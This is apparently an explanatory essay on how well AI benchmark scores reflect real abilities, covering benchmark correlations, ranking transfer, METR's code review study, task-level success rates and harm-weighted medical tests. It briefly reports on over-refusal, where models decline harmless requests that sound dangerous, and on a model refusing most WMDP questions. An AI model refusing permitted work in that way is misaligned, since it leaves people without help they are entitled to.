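About 78% of the papers defined what they were measuring, but almost half of those definitions covered contested concepts such as harmlessness. Of all the papers, only 53.4% gave any evidence that the benchmark measured what it was supposed to, and about a third compared it with other benchmarks for similar abilities.

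These figures are approximate, because two reviewers reading the same paper agreed only moderately, scoring 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The review also left out benchmarks that companies released without a conference paper. A benchmark can fall short of several recommendations and still measure a narrow ability well. Bean and colleagues judge GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, to be generally valid as a test of grade-school mathematics. Citing it as evidence of logical reasoning is a problem because each question also requires reading comprehension and arithmetic, and a failure in any of these skills produces a wrong answer.

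### Comparing 56 benchmarks

A benchmark can be a good test even if its paper omits the checks. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on up to 1,000 items from each of 56 benchmarks to find out whether the benchmarks measure the abilities they name. Seventeen were meant to test capabilities, which the team grouped as reasoning, knowledge, comprehension and summarisation. The other 39 were meant to test safety, in seven groups including bias, ethics, privacy and refusal of harmful requests.

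Psychologists usually compare a new test with one they already trust. AI has hardly any trusted tests, so Desai and colleagues compared whole groups. They ranked the models on each benchmark and calculated the Spearman correlation between every two rankings:

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_m d_m^2}{n(n^2-1)}.$$

Here $n$ is the number of models and $d_m$ is the difference between model $m$'s ranks on the two benchmarks. The correlation is 1 if both benchmarks put the models in the same order, around 0 if the orders are unrelated and −1 if one order is the reverse of the other.

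The team first dropped eight benchmarks with unreliable rankings. Four were saturated, and on the other four, the required answer format affected the results more than ability did. In one of these, bAbI, the instructions called for a one-word reply, but 52 of the 1,000 items had a two-word answer such as "west north". Forty-seven of the models got all 52 wrong.

Among the remaining capability benchmarks, two with the same label agreed no more closely, on average, than two with different labels. The difference was zero to two decimal places once the team excluded summarisation, which did differ from the rest. A "knowledge" benchmark predicted the ranking on a "reasoning" benchmark about as well as another reasoning benchmark would have.

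Safety benchmarks had the opposite problem. Those with the same label often agreed only weakly, and some pairs of bias, refusal or safety-detection benchmarks ranked the models in nearly unrelated or even opposite orders. The average correlation between benchmarks with the same label was 0.29 lower for safety than for capabilities. Desai and colleagues do not conclude from this that the benchmarks are badly made, since a word like "bias" covers many things. A model that avoids stereotypes about strength may still treat job applicants unequally. But a company's good score on one bias benchmark is little evidence of how its model would do on another.

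One pair of safety labels clearly passed the check. Over-refusal benchmarks use harmless requests that sound dangerous to catch models that are too cautious. Models that were better at refusing harmful requests tended to be worse at accepting harmless ones, with an average correlation of −0.42. A developer who reports only the refusal score therefore leaves out a drawback that the over-refusal score would show.

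Some safety scores also depend heavily on capability. WMDP asks multiple-choice questions about hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and computer security, and a low score counts as safe. A model that knows more science will tend to look more dangerous. Refusing to answer also lowers the score. Claude Sonnet 4.5 declined 666 of 1,000 questions, and each refusal counted as wrong, so its score reflects both its refusals and the gaps in its knowledge.

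### The same question, item by item

Rankings hide which items a model got right. For the 37 benchmarks with simple right-or-wrong marks, Desai and colleagues also used the one-parameter item response model. This is the curve that Land and Bikel used to find wrong answer keys, with only the model's ability $\theta_m$ and the item's difficulty $b_i$ left in it:

$$P_{mi} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta_m-b_i)}}.$$

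When ability and difficulty are equal, the model has a 50% chance of answering correctly. If ability is one unit above difficulty, the chance is 73%, and at two units it is 88%.

For each pair of benchmarks, the team fitted two versions of this formula to 80% of the answers and used them to predict the rest. One version gave each model a single ability for both benchmarks, and the other gave it a separate ability for each. If two benchmarks measure the same thing, separate abilities should hardly improve the predictions.

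The team scored the formula's predictions by the chance that it rates a randomly chosen right answer as more likely to be right than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing would score 0.5 and perfect prediction 1. The table gives the average improvement in this score from using separate abilities.

| Pair of benchmarks | Improvement |
|---|---|
| Two knowledge benchmarks | 0.002 |
| Two reasoning benchmarks | 0.016 |
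| One reasoning and one knowledge benchmark | 0.011 |
| Two capability benchmarks with the same label | 0.012 |
| Two safety benchmarks with the same label | 0.032 |
| One refusal and one over-refusal benchmark | 0.062 |

Separating reasoning from knowledge helped less than separating one reasoning benchmark from another. This is evidence against the idea that the two labels name separate abilities, at least as these benchmarks test them. By default, models had only five tokens for a multiple-choice answer, too few to write out any reasoning, so the reasoning tests may have been closer to tests of recall.

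The formula assumes that each benchmark measures a single ability. Desai and colleagues accept that this is wrong for some benchmarks, and treat a large improvement in the predictions as a reason to examine a benchmark more closely. The two methods also give conflicting results for a few pairs of benchmarks. The models' rankings on the bias benchmark CALM and the reasoning benchmark EntityMatching correlated at 0.57, yet treating the abilities they measure as separate improved the predictions by 0.063.

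### A bias test that tracked reasoning

BBQ is a set of questions about social stereotypes. In one item, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the question is who is strong. The right answer is that the text does not give enough information to tell. A model that picks John may be biased, but the choice may also just be a reading error.

Models' rankings on BBQ accuracy correlated more strongly with their rankings on reasoning benchmarks than with those on other bias benchmarks. The difference in correlation was 0.15, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.07 to 0.23. An improvement in general reasoning could therefore be mistaken for a reduction in bias. This matters because developers rely on BBQ, which according to Desai and colleagues was the only bias benchmark reported at the releases of GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

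The result doesn't prove that BBQ fails to measure bias, because bias benchmarks agree so poorly with one another that any of them could look out of place in the group. The wording of BBQ's items is stronger evidence, since it shows why poor reasoning alone would lower the score.

DecodingTrust-Fair, another bias benchmark, asks models to predict from a list of attributes, including race and gender, whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year, and penalises differences between groups. A model that knows more about real income inequality may therefore make more unequal predictions and get a worse score. The benchmark's rankings correlated negatively with those of knowledge benchmarks, and this correlation was stronger than the one with other bias benchmarks.

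Format also had an effect. Desai and colleagues found that a single benchmark's gender and race scores agreed better with each other than two tests of gender bias did, by a wide margin of 0.72. The reverse would be expected if bias benchmarks measured gender bias and racial bias as distinct traits. The multiple-choice version of SG-Bench, which tests refusal, ranked models more like other multiple-choice tests than like other refusal tests.

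The evidence for the team's broader claim about format is weaker. In a regression on reasoning, comprehension and refusal benchmarks, sharing a model grader predicted agreement between two benchmarks far better than sharing a label. But every benchmark with a model grader was a refusal test, and only one refusal test had no model grader, so the regression cannot cleanly separate the effect of the grader from the difference between refusal and capability tests.

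The main findings do not depend on the older models. When the team split the sample at October 2024, eight of nine results held in both halves, and the gap in agreement between capability and safety benchmarks was larger among the newer models.

### One general ability, or something else?

Capability benchmarks may agree because models have a general ability. Psychologists have debated the same idea since 1904, when Charles Spearman noticed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others and attributed this to general intelligence, or $g$. If language models have something similar, a reasoning test and a knowledge test should agree, and their agreement would not be a flaw in either test. Desai and colleagues acknowledge that they did not remove such a general dimension before comparing the labels.

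It is well established that models that score well on one benchmark tend to score well on others. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, collected published scores and found that all 28 correlations among eight benchmarks were positive, with an average of 0.82. For 19 models with scores on five benchmarks, a single weighted sum of the scores captured 90% of the variation between models. The comparable figure for human test scores is typically 40–60%. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found that one factor explained 75% of the variation across 156 models and ten benchmarks.

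Such percentages sound like extra evidence for a general ability, but they mostly restate the correlations. With $K$ tests and an average correlation of $\bar r$, the share that a single component captures is roughly

$$\frac{1+(K-1)\,\bar r}{K}.$$

Newer models are better at nearly everything, which raises every correlation. When Krakauer removed the trend over time, the average correlation among the five benchmarks was 0.71, for which the formula gives 77%, the same share that Krakauer reports. The correlation is still high, so progress over time cannot fully explain it.

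Scores could also correlate for reasons other than a general ability. Models learn from much the same web text, developers work to improve the same well-known scores, and tests can overlap in the small skills they require. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, argues that the dominant factor is largely a stand-in for model size. A statistical model that accounted for size separately fitted the scores better without the dominant factor. This does not refute general ability, because developers may produce it by making models bigger.

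Krakauer also looked for specialisation by subtracting the general component from the scores. What remained of the scores on hard mathematics and science questions still rose and fell together, as did simple arithmetic and coding, but when one pair rose, the other tended to fall. This pattern is partly a product of the method, because subtracting a common component from five equally weighted tests pushes the remaining correlations to about −0.25 on average, regardless of the underlying abilities. Krakauer's average was −0.24. The grouping of the tests is more informative than the negative correlations between the groups, but it comes from only 19 models.

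The data show that many capability benchmarks are interchangeable for ranking models overall, which fits the finding that rankings tend to hold across datasets. A developer's high scores for both "knowledge" and "reasoning" are therefore weaker evidence than two independent results would be. The data don't show whether one mechanism inside the models causes the agreement between benchmarks. Researchers could test that by training a model to improve one ability and checking whether the others improve too.

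Correlations also cannot reveal a weakness that all the models share. If every model scored 30 points lower on patients' messages than on exam questions, the correlation between the two sets of scores would still be perfect. To detect such a weakness, a health service would need to compare the exam with something other than another benchmark.

### A medical exam against patient records

Alaa and colleagues made such a comparison for MedQA, a benchmark built from US medical licensing questions. The correct answer to each question was a drug or a diagnosis, and for each one they found ten real patient notes in which a doctor had reached the same decision. They tested whether seven models could make the right decision from those notes.

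All seven models scored lower on the notes than on the exam. GPT-4 fell from 71% to 28%, while Llama 3 fell only from 54% to 48%, the highest score on the notes. The paper describes the relationship between exam and real-world accuracy as modest, but the rank correlation in its figures is about zero. Seven models are too few for a precise estimate, but the exam would have been a poor guide to choosing among them.

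The team also checked whether models did better on the matching notes when they had answered the exam question correctly. GPT-4 barely did, with accuracy rising from 28% to 29%, while the other models gained 3 to 14 points. Some of what the exam measures does seem to carry over, but even Llama 3, the best case, got only 56% of the notes right for questions it had answered correctly.

The notes contained many more medical details than the exam questions, often irrelevant to the decision, and came without answer options. Adding more options to the exam questions lowered every model's score, so part of the drop probably comes from losing the multiple-choice format. GPT-4 also often failed to give an answer on the notes, which makes its 28% hard to interpret as a measure of knowledge. Matching cases by their final answer may have paired questions with patients who had little else in common. All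 these models are now old, so the percentages don't measure how current systems perform.

Researchers can still apply the method to new models, and Alaa and colleagues propose making it routine. Hospitals would test public benchmarks against their own records and publish how well the scores predicted performance there, without sharing patient data. Benchmark developers would then compete on how many hospitals had validated their benchmarks. For the patient-advice system, this would be better evidence of medical judgement than another exam. However, doctors' notes cannot show how patients would describe their symptoms to a chatbot or act on its advice. Learning that requires randomised studies with real users.

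## What carries over from a benchmark score to work in a domain

Alaa and colleagues compared seven models and found that their ranking on a medical exam did not predict their ranking on patient notes. If that were typical, it would be hard to explain how researchers advanced machine learning so far by competing over benchmark scores. Moritz Hardt, who has developed the strongest defence of benchmarks, concedes most of the criticism. Quanta Magazine quotes him calling them "the mistake that made machine learning". Statisticians advise researchers to lock test data away, but machine learning researchers put it on the internet and tuned models against it for years. Hardt argues that this worked because researchers mainly needed benchmarks to rank competing methods correctly, and the rankings, unlike the accuracy figures, usually carry over to other datasets.

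### Rankings on new pictures

Much of the evidence comes from ImageNet. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) tested existing models on new photographs from the same website as the originals, in the same 1,000 categories, with labels again checked by people. The models lost 11 to 14 points of accuracy, but those that did better on the old photographs generally did better on the new ones too. The size of the drop depended on how the photographs were selected. On another version of the new test set, with five guesses allowed per photograph, the 13 best models lost only 0.5 to 1 point, and none moved more than one place in the ranking.

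New photographs of the same things are a mild test of Hardt's argument. For *ImageNot*, Salaudeen and Hardt (2024) built a dataset the same size as ImageNet but otherwise as different as they could make it. They listed the nouns in the captions of LAION-5B, a collection of over five billion captioned pictures from the web, and removed every noun that ImageNet covered. They then used a language model to compare the dictionary definition of each remaining noun with the captions, and kept the closest matches, which gave them 1,000 categories with 1,000 pictures each.

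Because nobody checked the dataset's labels by eye, far more of them are wrong than in ImageNet. Its categories, such as "cleats" and "batter", are also unrelated to one another, whereas ImageNet has 147 categories of dogs. A neural network trained to tell which of the two datasets a picture came from was right 97% of the time.

Salaudeen and Hardt took nine network designs, from AlexNet to much more recent ones, and trained each from scratch on ImageNot. Most earlier studies had reused networks already trained on ImageNet, which made it hard to separate the quality of a design from what the network had learned there. Salaudeen and Hardt also knew which ranking they hoped to see, and could have kept adjusting a design until it ranked where they expected. To prevent this, they fixed the tuning rules in advance and gave every design the same budget.

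The nine designs ranked in the same order on ImageNot as on ImageNet. AlexNet came last on both, with 57% accuracy on ImageNet and about 40% on ImageNot. EfficientNet V2 came first, with 85% and about 60%. It was about 1.5 times as accurate as AlexNet on both datasets, although its accuracy dropped by about 25 points from ImageNet to ImageNot. Across all nine designs, the improvements over AlexNet on the two datasets had a correlation of 0.99.

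Simple arithmetic shows how a ranking can stay the same on such a messy test. Suppose 30% of the labels are random, so a system almost never matches them. A system with true accuracy $a$ then scores about $0.7a$. AlexNet's 57% becomes 40% and EfficientNet's 85% becomes 60%, close to the real figures and in the same order. Random labels explain only part of the drop, because ImageNot's pictures are also more varied. But any fault that reduces every score in the same proportion leaves the order unchanged. Leaked answers can change it, because they help only the models that memorised them.

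The experiment is strong evidence about large differences between designs but weaker evidence about close competitors, which most buyers have to choose between. The nine designs span roughly a decade of progress, and almost any reasonable test would put EfficientNet above AlexNet. When Salaudeen and Hardt blurred, cropped and otherwise distorted the test pictures, ConvNeXt overtook EfficientNet on both datasets. They also cite an earlier study in which the ImageNet order did not replicate cleanly on some smaller, older datasets. Both ImageNet and ImageNot consist of pictures from the web, so the order might not hold for X-rays or footage from a factory camera. Salaudeen and Hardt warn against extending their result to benchmarks used to measure what a model can do.

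### When models have prepared differently

In the ImageNot experiment, every model design was trained on the same images before the test. But a health service chooses between finished products, which companies have trained on different and mostly undisclosed data. One company may have trained its model on thousands of exam-style medical questions and another on very few. The first model could then get a higher exam score even if the second would do better after the same training.

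Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, report that language-model benchmarks often give contradictory rankings, even when they are meant to test similar skills. To address this, they trained 61 models on the same practice material for each of 24 benchmarks before testing them, and the rankings agreed better.

*Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) describes a form of equal preparation that needs no such practice material. Before preparation, the models' ranking on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, differed considerably from their ranking on MathQA, another mathematics benchmark. Afterwards the two rankings agreed much more closely. Rankings on GSM8K and a variant of it agreed both before and after preparation, which is a useful check because a procedure that simply made all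 rankings more alike would be worthless.

These findings don't necessarily contradict the strong correlations between benchmarks that Krakauer found in published scores. Those correlations partly reflect progress over time, and models of similar strength can still rank differently from one benchmark to the next.

Equal preparation helps show which model has the most potential. That matters to a researcher, or to a hospital that plans to train a model further on its own records, but less to a health service that will use a product unmodified. Zhang and colleagues accept that direct testing remains useful for judging whether a model is ready to deploy.

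Leaderboards that combine several benchmarks are even less stable. Hardt points out that adding weak models to such a leaderboard can change the order of the leaders. Suppose a leaderboard averages each system's rank on three benchmarks. System A comes first on two and second on the third, for an average of 1.33. System B comes second on two and first on the third, for an average of 1.67, so A leads.

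Then two weaker systems join. They rank behind A and B on the first two benchmarks but between B and A on the third. A falls to fourth on that benchmark, so its average rank becomes 2. B's average stays at 1.67, which puts B in the lead although neither A nor B has changed.

A health service could still use a ranking to cut a list of ten products to three, especially if the ranking held across several benchmarks. It could not use the ranking to decide whether any of the three was good enough.

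### Code that passes the tests and code that a project accepts

Research on software has measured how far a benchmark score can overstate the usefulness of a system's work. SWE-bench Verified accepts any repair that passes its hidden tests, and those tests have known flaws. The maintainers who decide which changes go into an open-source project's code also care whether a change is readable, follows the project's conventions and leaves the rest of the program working.

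In March 2026 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published a comparison of the two standards. Four maintainers from three of the benchmark's twelve projects reviewed 296 code changes by five models, 265 of which had passed the automatic tests. The reviewers did not know whether a person or a model had written each change, and METR asked them to decide as they would in real life.

Maintainers can be strict or inconsistent with anyone's code. METR therefore also gave them 47 changes that people had written and the projects had accepted at the time. This time the maintainers accepted only 68% of them. METR took 68% as the standard for good work and divided the models' acceptance rates by it. If maintainers would accept a model's changes on 34% of the tasks, its adjusted rate is

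$$\frac{34\%}{68\%} = 50\%.$$

After this adjustment, maintainers' acceptance rates were on average 24.2 points below the automatic scores, compared with 34.9 points without it. These figures imply that the models passed the tests on about 58% of the tasks, while maintainers would have accepted their changes on about 23%, or 33% after adjustment. METR assumed that maintainers would reject every change that failed the automatic tests. A small check supported this assumption. Maintainers looked at failed changes for 27 tasks and found an acceptable change for only one.

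The adjustment makes the comparison fairer but adds uncertainty. With only 47 human changes, the true acceptance rate for human work could plausibly be anywhere from 55% to 81%. METR's margin of error for the 24-point gap does not include this uncertainty. At 55%, the gap would be about 16 points, and at 81%, about 30. Reviewers may also have recognised some of the human changes, since their projects had merged them long before. If so, 68% is too high a standard and the adjusted gap is too large. There is still good evidence that a gap exists, and METR found one in all three projects.

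Some of the rejected changes had only style problems. Others broke unrelated code or did not fix the reported problem, even though they had passed the tests. The reasons for rejection also varied between models, which the benchmark did not show. GPT-5 had 61 changes that passed the tests and Claude Opus 4 had 60, but METR found GPT-5 substantially weaker than Anthropic's models on code quality.

METR does not conclude that the models cannot write acceptable code. Each model had one attempt, while a human programmer normally revises a change after a reviewer comments. METR expects that better instructions could fix many of the problems. The maintainers also reviewed the code without the projects' usual automatic checks, but METR asked them to overlook missing tests, which made acceptance easier.

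The study covers part of one benchmark, and its human repairs changed only about 17 lines on average. Its newest model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, is more than a year old, so the 24-point figure may not apply to current agents. METR also found weak evidence that acceptance rates were rising more slowly than automatic scores, by 9.6 points a year with a standard error of 5.5. Among models that led the field when they came out, the difference was 4.1 points with a standard error of 12.1, which is far too uncertain to show a trend.

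METR's results are compatible with Hardt's argument, and METR says it is not advising against using benchmarks to compare models. But if a software company took a score of 58% to mean that an agent would acceptably solve 58% of the company's problems, it could plan for far too few reviewers.

### Different tasks within one domain

An accurate success rate for a whole domain can still be misleading, because success rates differ between tasks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) examines how coding agents affect the company's own AI research. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports OpenAI's estimates of how often agents succeeded without human help between 1 August and 18 October 2026. The estimated rate was 79% for monitoring training runs for problems and 25% for writing the code that serves finished models to users.

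The average of the two rates is 52%, which is far from the rate for either kind of work. A team's own average depends on which tasks it gives to agents. If four-fifths of its tasks are monitoring and the rest are serving code, agents will succeed on about 68%. If the proportions are reversed, they will succeed on about 36%. A manager who knew only the overall rate might check the monitoring too closely and the serving code not closely enough.

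Longer tasks were also harder. In October, agents completed 46% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight. In March, the rates were 23% and 13%. OpenAI cautions that researchers may have changed what they assign to agents, so the rise may not be due only to improved ability.

The overall success rate can change a lot when the mix of tasks changes. Suppose agents succeed on 79% of monitoring tasks and 25% of serving tasks, and a team delegates only these two kinds of work. If monitoring grows from a tenth of the delegated tasks to half, the overall success rate rises from 30% to 52%, even though the agents have not improved.

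Researchers also choose which tasks to delegate. If they give agents only the serving code that looks easy, 25% is too high for serving code in general. If they keep the routine work and delegate problems they are stuck on, it is too low. The figures are valuable because they come from actual work, but they are estimates for the tasks one company's researchers chose to delegate. Another company would need to count its own successes task by task.

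### Averages and emergencies

Differences between tasks matter most when some mistakes do much more harm than others. Suppose the health service tests two patient-advice systems on the same 1,000 cases, 900 of them routine and 100 emergencies.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Routine cases right | 855 of 900 (95%) | 891 of 900 (99%) |
| Emergencies right | 95 of 100 (95%) | 70 of 100 (70%) |
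| All cases right | 950 of 1,000 (95.0%) | 961 of 1,000 (96.1%) |
| Emergencies missed | 5 | 30 |

B has the higher average because it makes 36 fewer mistakes on routine cases, which outweighs its 25 extra mistakes on emergencies. To weight the mistakes by their harm, let a mistake on a routine case cost 1 unit and a missed emergency cost $w$ units. The total costs are

$$C_A = 45 + 5w, \qquad C_B = 9 + 30w.$$

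| Cost of a missed emergency | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 39 |
| 10 | 95 | 309 |
| 100 | 545 | 3,009 |

The two systems' errors are equally bad overall when $w = 36/25 = 1.44$, and A is better when $w$ is higher. The service would find it very hard to agree on exactly how many unnecessary appointments are as bad as one missed heart attack, but to choose A it only needs to agree that the number is above 1.44.

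The difference on emergencies is also more reliable than the difference in overall score. B's overall lead is 1.1 points with a standard error of about 0.9, so chance could easily explain it. A's lead on emergencies is 25 points with a standard error of about 5, so it is almost certainly real. A leaderboard that shows only the overall score would rank B first and leave out A's lead on emergencies.

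The ranking by plain accuracy also depends on the mix of cases, which the people who assemble the test choose. With 200 emergencies among the 1,000 cases, B would score 93.2% and A would still score 95%, so the two systems would swap ranks.

Real enquiries may include far fewer emergencies than the test. If only one in 100 is an emergency, B's advantage on routine cases counts for more, and A is the better choice only if missing an emergency is more than about 16 times as bad as a mistake on a routine case. A would probably still be better if the emergency were a heart attack and the routine mistake a wasted appointment. B could be better for a service whose urgent cases were less dangerous and whose routine mistakes were more serious. Choosing between them requires separate accuracy figures for routine cases and emergencies, an estimate of how common each is in use, and a judgment of how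 bad each kind of mistake would be.

Rankings on ImageNet were more robust to changes in scoring. Freiesleben and Zezulka report that models keep largely the same order whether they get one guess per picture or five. But both rules weight every picture equally. The order of A and B reverses because the new rule gives much more weight to the cases on which B is weak than to the others.

### Medical advice scored by its potential for harm

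Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025), in *First, do NOHARM*, built a medical benchmark that gives more weight to more dangerous mistakes. They started with 100 real cases in which a doctor had written to a specialist for advice, and added 1,000 variants. For each case, specialists rated many possible actions, such as ordering a urine culture or starting an antibiotic, by how far the benefit outweighed the harm and how severe the consequences of a mistake would be.

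Leading language models were already scoring near the maximum on traditional tests of medical knowledge, but it was unclear whether more knowledge meant safer advice. The main comparison covered 20 general language models and four clinical tools that look up medical sources before answering. Following a system's advice could have caused severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the system, compared with 37% for doing nothing. In more than 80% of the severe errors, the system failed to recommend something the patient needed.

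The score combines precision, the share of recommended actions that are appropriate, with recall, the share of appropriate actions that the system recommends. It is their harmonic mean,

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}},$$

with heavier weights for errors that could do more harm. Suppose that a patient needs four things and the advice covers three of them, with nothing inappropriate added. Precision is 100%, recall is 75% and the unweighted score is 86%. If the missing item is an urgent referral that counts five times as much as each of the others, recall falls to 3/8 and the score to 55%. The weight of five is only an illustration, but it shows how sensible advice with one dangerous gap can go from a good score to a poor one.

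The four clinical tools scored better as a group than the four strongest general models, and had the lowest rates of potentially severe errors. The differences among the clinical tools were not statistically significant, so a hospital could use the results to favour this type of product, but not to choose one of the four tools. Prompts that encouraged complete advice improved the general models and made the clinical tools worse, though the clinical tools stayed ahead.

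Hardt's argument held up well on new cases of the same kind. Wu and colleagues published some of the cases and kept the rest private, and the systems' rankings on the two sets correlated at 0.92. To see whether memorisation could explain this, the team trained one model on the public cases and gave another the answers in its prompt. Both scored almost perfectly on the public set but not on the private one, and none of the tested systems showed that pattern. However, all the cases came from one academic medical centre, and doctors had written them for other doctors, so the agreement is not evidence that the same ranking would hold for patients' own messages.

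Scores carried over less well from models to finished products. Most of the testing sent questions to the systems automatically through a programming interface, but the team also entered some cases by hand into products for clinicians. Wherever both kinds of result were available, the product scored lower. The two rounds were run at somewhat different times in spring 2026, so updates to the systems could explain part of the difference. A hospital would still be safer testing the product its doctors will use than relying on a score for the model inside it.

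## How a domain-grounded test is built

Building a test for a particular use starts with the decision that the result has to inform. For a patient-advice system, that might be whether the health service should offer it at night to adults who would otherwise wait on the telephone line. This question is specific enough to test, unlike whether the system is any good, because it specifies the users, the hours and the alternative. The service should also write down in advance which result would lead it to reject the system, such as a higher rate of missed emergencies than the nurses on the line have, because otherwise almost any score can look acceptable.

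The builders then describe the operational domain, including any limits on the system's use. The night service might have no access to medical records and exclude questions about children under two. Some parents will ask about a baby anyway, so the test also needs cases outside those limits, where the right response is to send the parent elsewhere.

### Which tasks, and how many of each

The next step is to list the tasks and estimate how often each comes up and how much harm a mistake would do. Suppose 1,000 night-time enquiries break down as follows (all numbers are invented).

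| Kind of enquiry | Number | Error rate | Mistakes | Harm per mistake | Total harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency | 10 | 5% | 0.5 | 100 | 50 |
| Needs a doctor today | 190 | 10% | 19 | 10 | 190 |
| Minor complaint | 800 | 4% | 32 | 1 | 32 |

People who need a doctor the same day suffer 70% of the total harm, although minor complaints are more common and emergencies are more dangerous. A test that concentrated on either of those would miss most of the harm.

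Testing 1,000 random enquiries would not work well either, because only about ten would be emergencies, far too few to measure a 5% error rate. The builders can instead collect 300 cases of each kind, measure the error rate for each kind, and use the real frequencies to calculate the total harm.

OpenAI had to choose tasks on a much larger scale for *GDPval*, a benchmark of professional work from across the US economy (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025). It took the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of GDP and looked in each for the five mainly computer-based occupations with the highest total wages. A language model labelled every task in a US Department of Labor database as digital or not. An occupation qualified if digital tasks made up at least 60% of its work, with relevant, important and frequent tasks counting for more. This produced 44 occupations, from software developers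 to audio technicians, whose workers together earn $3 trillion a year.

Frequency affected only the choice of occupations, so an everyday task counts no more than an occasional one. Each occupation contributed 30 tasks, five of them to a public set of 220. The public tasks cover 26 of 41 broad work activities but only 208 of the 1,470 specific tasks counted in the paper. A company could use the score to compare models on office work in general, but it would need its own list of tasks to learn how they perform on the work its staff do most.

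### From real cases to scenarios

Cases can come from records or experts. Recordings of calls to the night line preserve patients' own words, and hospital records can show which caller with "indigestion" was having a heart attack. Nurses can add dangerous situations too rare to appear in a few months of calls.

Where records are too sensitive to share, builders have to rely more on interviews. Choong, Greene and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Apples to Apples for AI Evaluations*, developed a repeatable way to turn interviews into scenarios. The team, from NIST and Carnegie Mellon University, wrote a worksheet with six entries: the use of AI, the sector, the people who use the system or are affected by it, the intended outcomes, the expected benefits and harms, and the measures of success. They tried it with experts in healthcare, content moderation and intelligence analysis, then used it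 to interview 17 experts from US financial services.

The researchers met two to four experts from one organisation at a time, usually for an hour, and asked about their top uses of AI. Six uses came out of these meetings:

- defending against cyberattacks
- helping programmers
- gathering evidence of financial crime
- filing reports of suspicious activity
- drafting credit memos
- supporting call-centre staff

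Claude Sonnet 4 expanded the six uses into 107 scenarios in three rounds. The financial-crime use, for example, led to scenarios about monitoring cryptocurrency transactions and tracing the real owners of companies. In the first round, the model wrote a title and a one-sentence description for each scenario. In the second, it added the users, intended outcomes, benefits, risks and measures of success. In the third, it wrote a narrative and an objective for red teamers (testers who try to make a system fail). After each round, two researchers checked every scenario and adjusted the prompts. Without these checks, an unrealistic title from the first round could have affected the later rounds.

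Anyone can trace each of the 107 scenarios to a use that a financial organisation considers important. The expert review is less convincing because the researchers did the checks between rounds themselves and brought in further finance experts only at the end. They have not yet tested their rubric for judging whether a scenario is ready to use, and the paper presents no results from AI systems. Each use has about the same number of scenarios regardless of how often it arises, so an average over all 107 would not estimate performance on a bank's actual workload.

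The writer of a scenario for the patient-advice system needs a clinical case and must also decide what the patient says first, what they reveal only if asked, and what they do not know. Correct advice serves as a proxy, a measurable stand-in for an outcome that the test cannot observe, such as whether the patient survives. Waters warns in *Measuring with Proxies and Scenarios in AI Evaluation* that a poorly chosen proxy can lead to optimising for the wrong outcome. Correct advice would be a poor proxy for survival if most patients ignored it.

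Clinicians who did not write the scenario should then judge its urgency without seeing the author's answer. If they disagree, the wording may be unclear, or good clinicians may differ on such cases. Discarding every disputed case would make the test easier than the real work, so the builders may do better to accept more than one answer. At least three people reviewed each GDPval task, including one from the same occupation who confirmed that a colleague could complete it with the information supplied.

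### Giving people the same cases

A score of 80% is hard to interpret until people have tried the same cases. The telephone nurses are the obvious human baseline for the night service, and they should receive the same information as the system.

Microsoft compared its diagnostic system MAI-DxO with physicians in a study that appeared in *Science* in October 2026. It turned published cases into simulated encounters rather than exam questions, so the AI or the physician had to ask questions and order tests before making a diagnosis. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) reports that on very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the AI was right 83% of the time, while generalist physicians with reference materials were right 36% of the time. On more typical emergency cases, the AI scored 80% and the physicians 47%.

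In this test, the system had to find the relevant facts for itself and still did far better than the physicians, although critics of exam-style benchmarks often expect more realistic tests to show that AI systems are worse than their scores suggest. The result is strong evidence about diagnosis in a simulation, but weaker evidence about replacing a doctor, who also examines and treats the patient and would normally send a very hard case to a specialist.

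GDPval compares models with professionals on finished work. The experts who wrote its tasks averaged 14 years' experience. Each task consists of a request, often with reference files, and a deliverable that a professional produced. In one, an audio technician must draw a one-page stage plan for a touring band, showing every amplifier, microphone and monitor speaker, with numbered inputs and outputs. According to Epoch AI, another expert in the occupation ranks the professional's version and the model's without knowing which is which. The graders may sometimes have guessed the source anyway, since Grok's output occasionally included its name. Each comparison took over an hour.

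In the first results, from autumn 2025, Claude Opus 4.1 did best, matching or beating the professional in 47.6% of comparisons. In April 2026, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026) reported 84.9% for GPT-5.5, 80.3% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 67.3% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Ties count in the model's favour, so a model exactly as good as the professional would score somewhat above 50%. If the two tied in a tenth of comparisons, for example, the model would score 55%. The April scores are well above any plausible level for parity.

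A win rate counts all losses equally. When other experts re-examined GPT-5's losing deliverables, they most often rated them acceptable but weaker than the professional's. They rated about 29% of the losing deliverables as either bad or catastrophic, and roughly 3% as catastrophic, which covers mistakes such as a wrong diagnosis or a recommendation to commit fraud. A company that sends documents out unchecked would need to know the rate of catastrophic failures more than the win rate.

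With a human baseline, a manager can also estimate whether a model saves time. Let $H$ be the time a professional needs for a task, $R$ the time to review the model's version, $M$ the time the model takes and $w$ the chance that its work is good enough. If the professional tries the model once and redoes the task when the result is poor, the average time is

$$T = M + R + (1-w)H.$$

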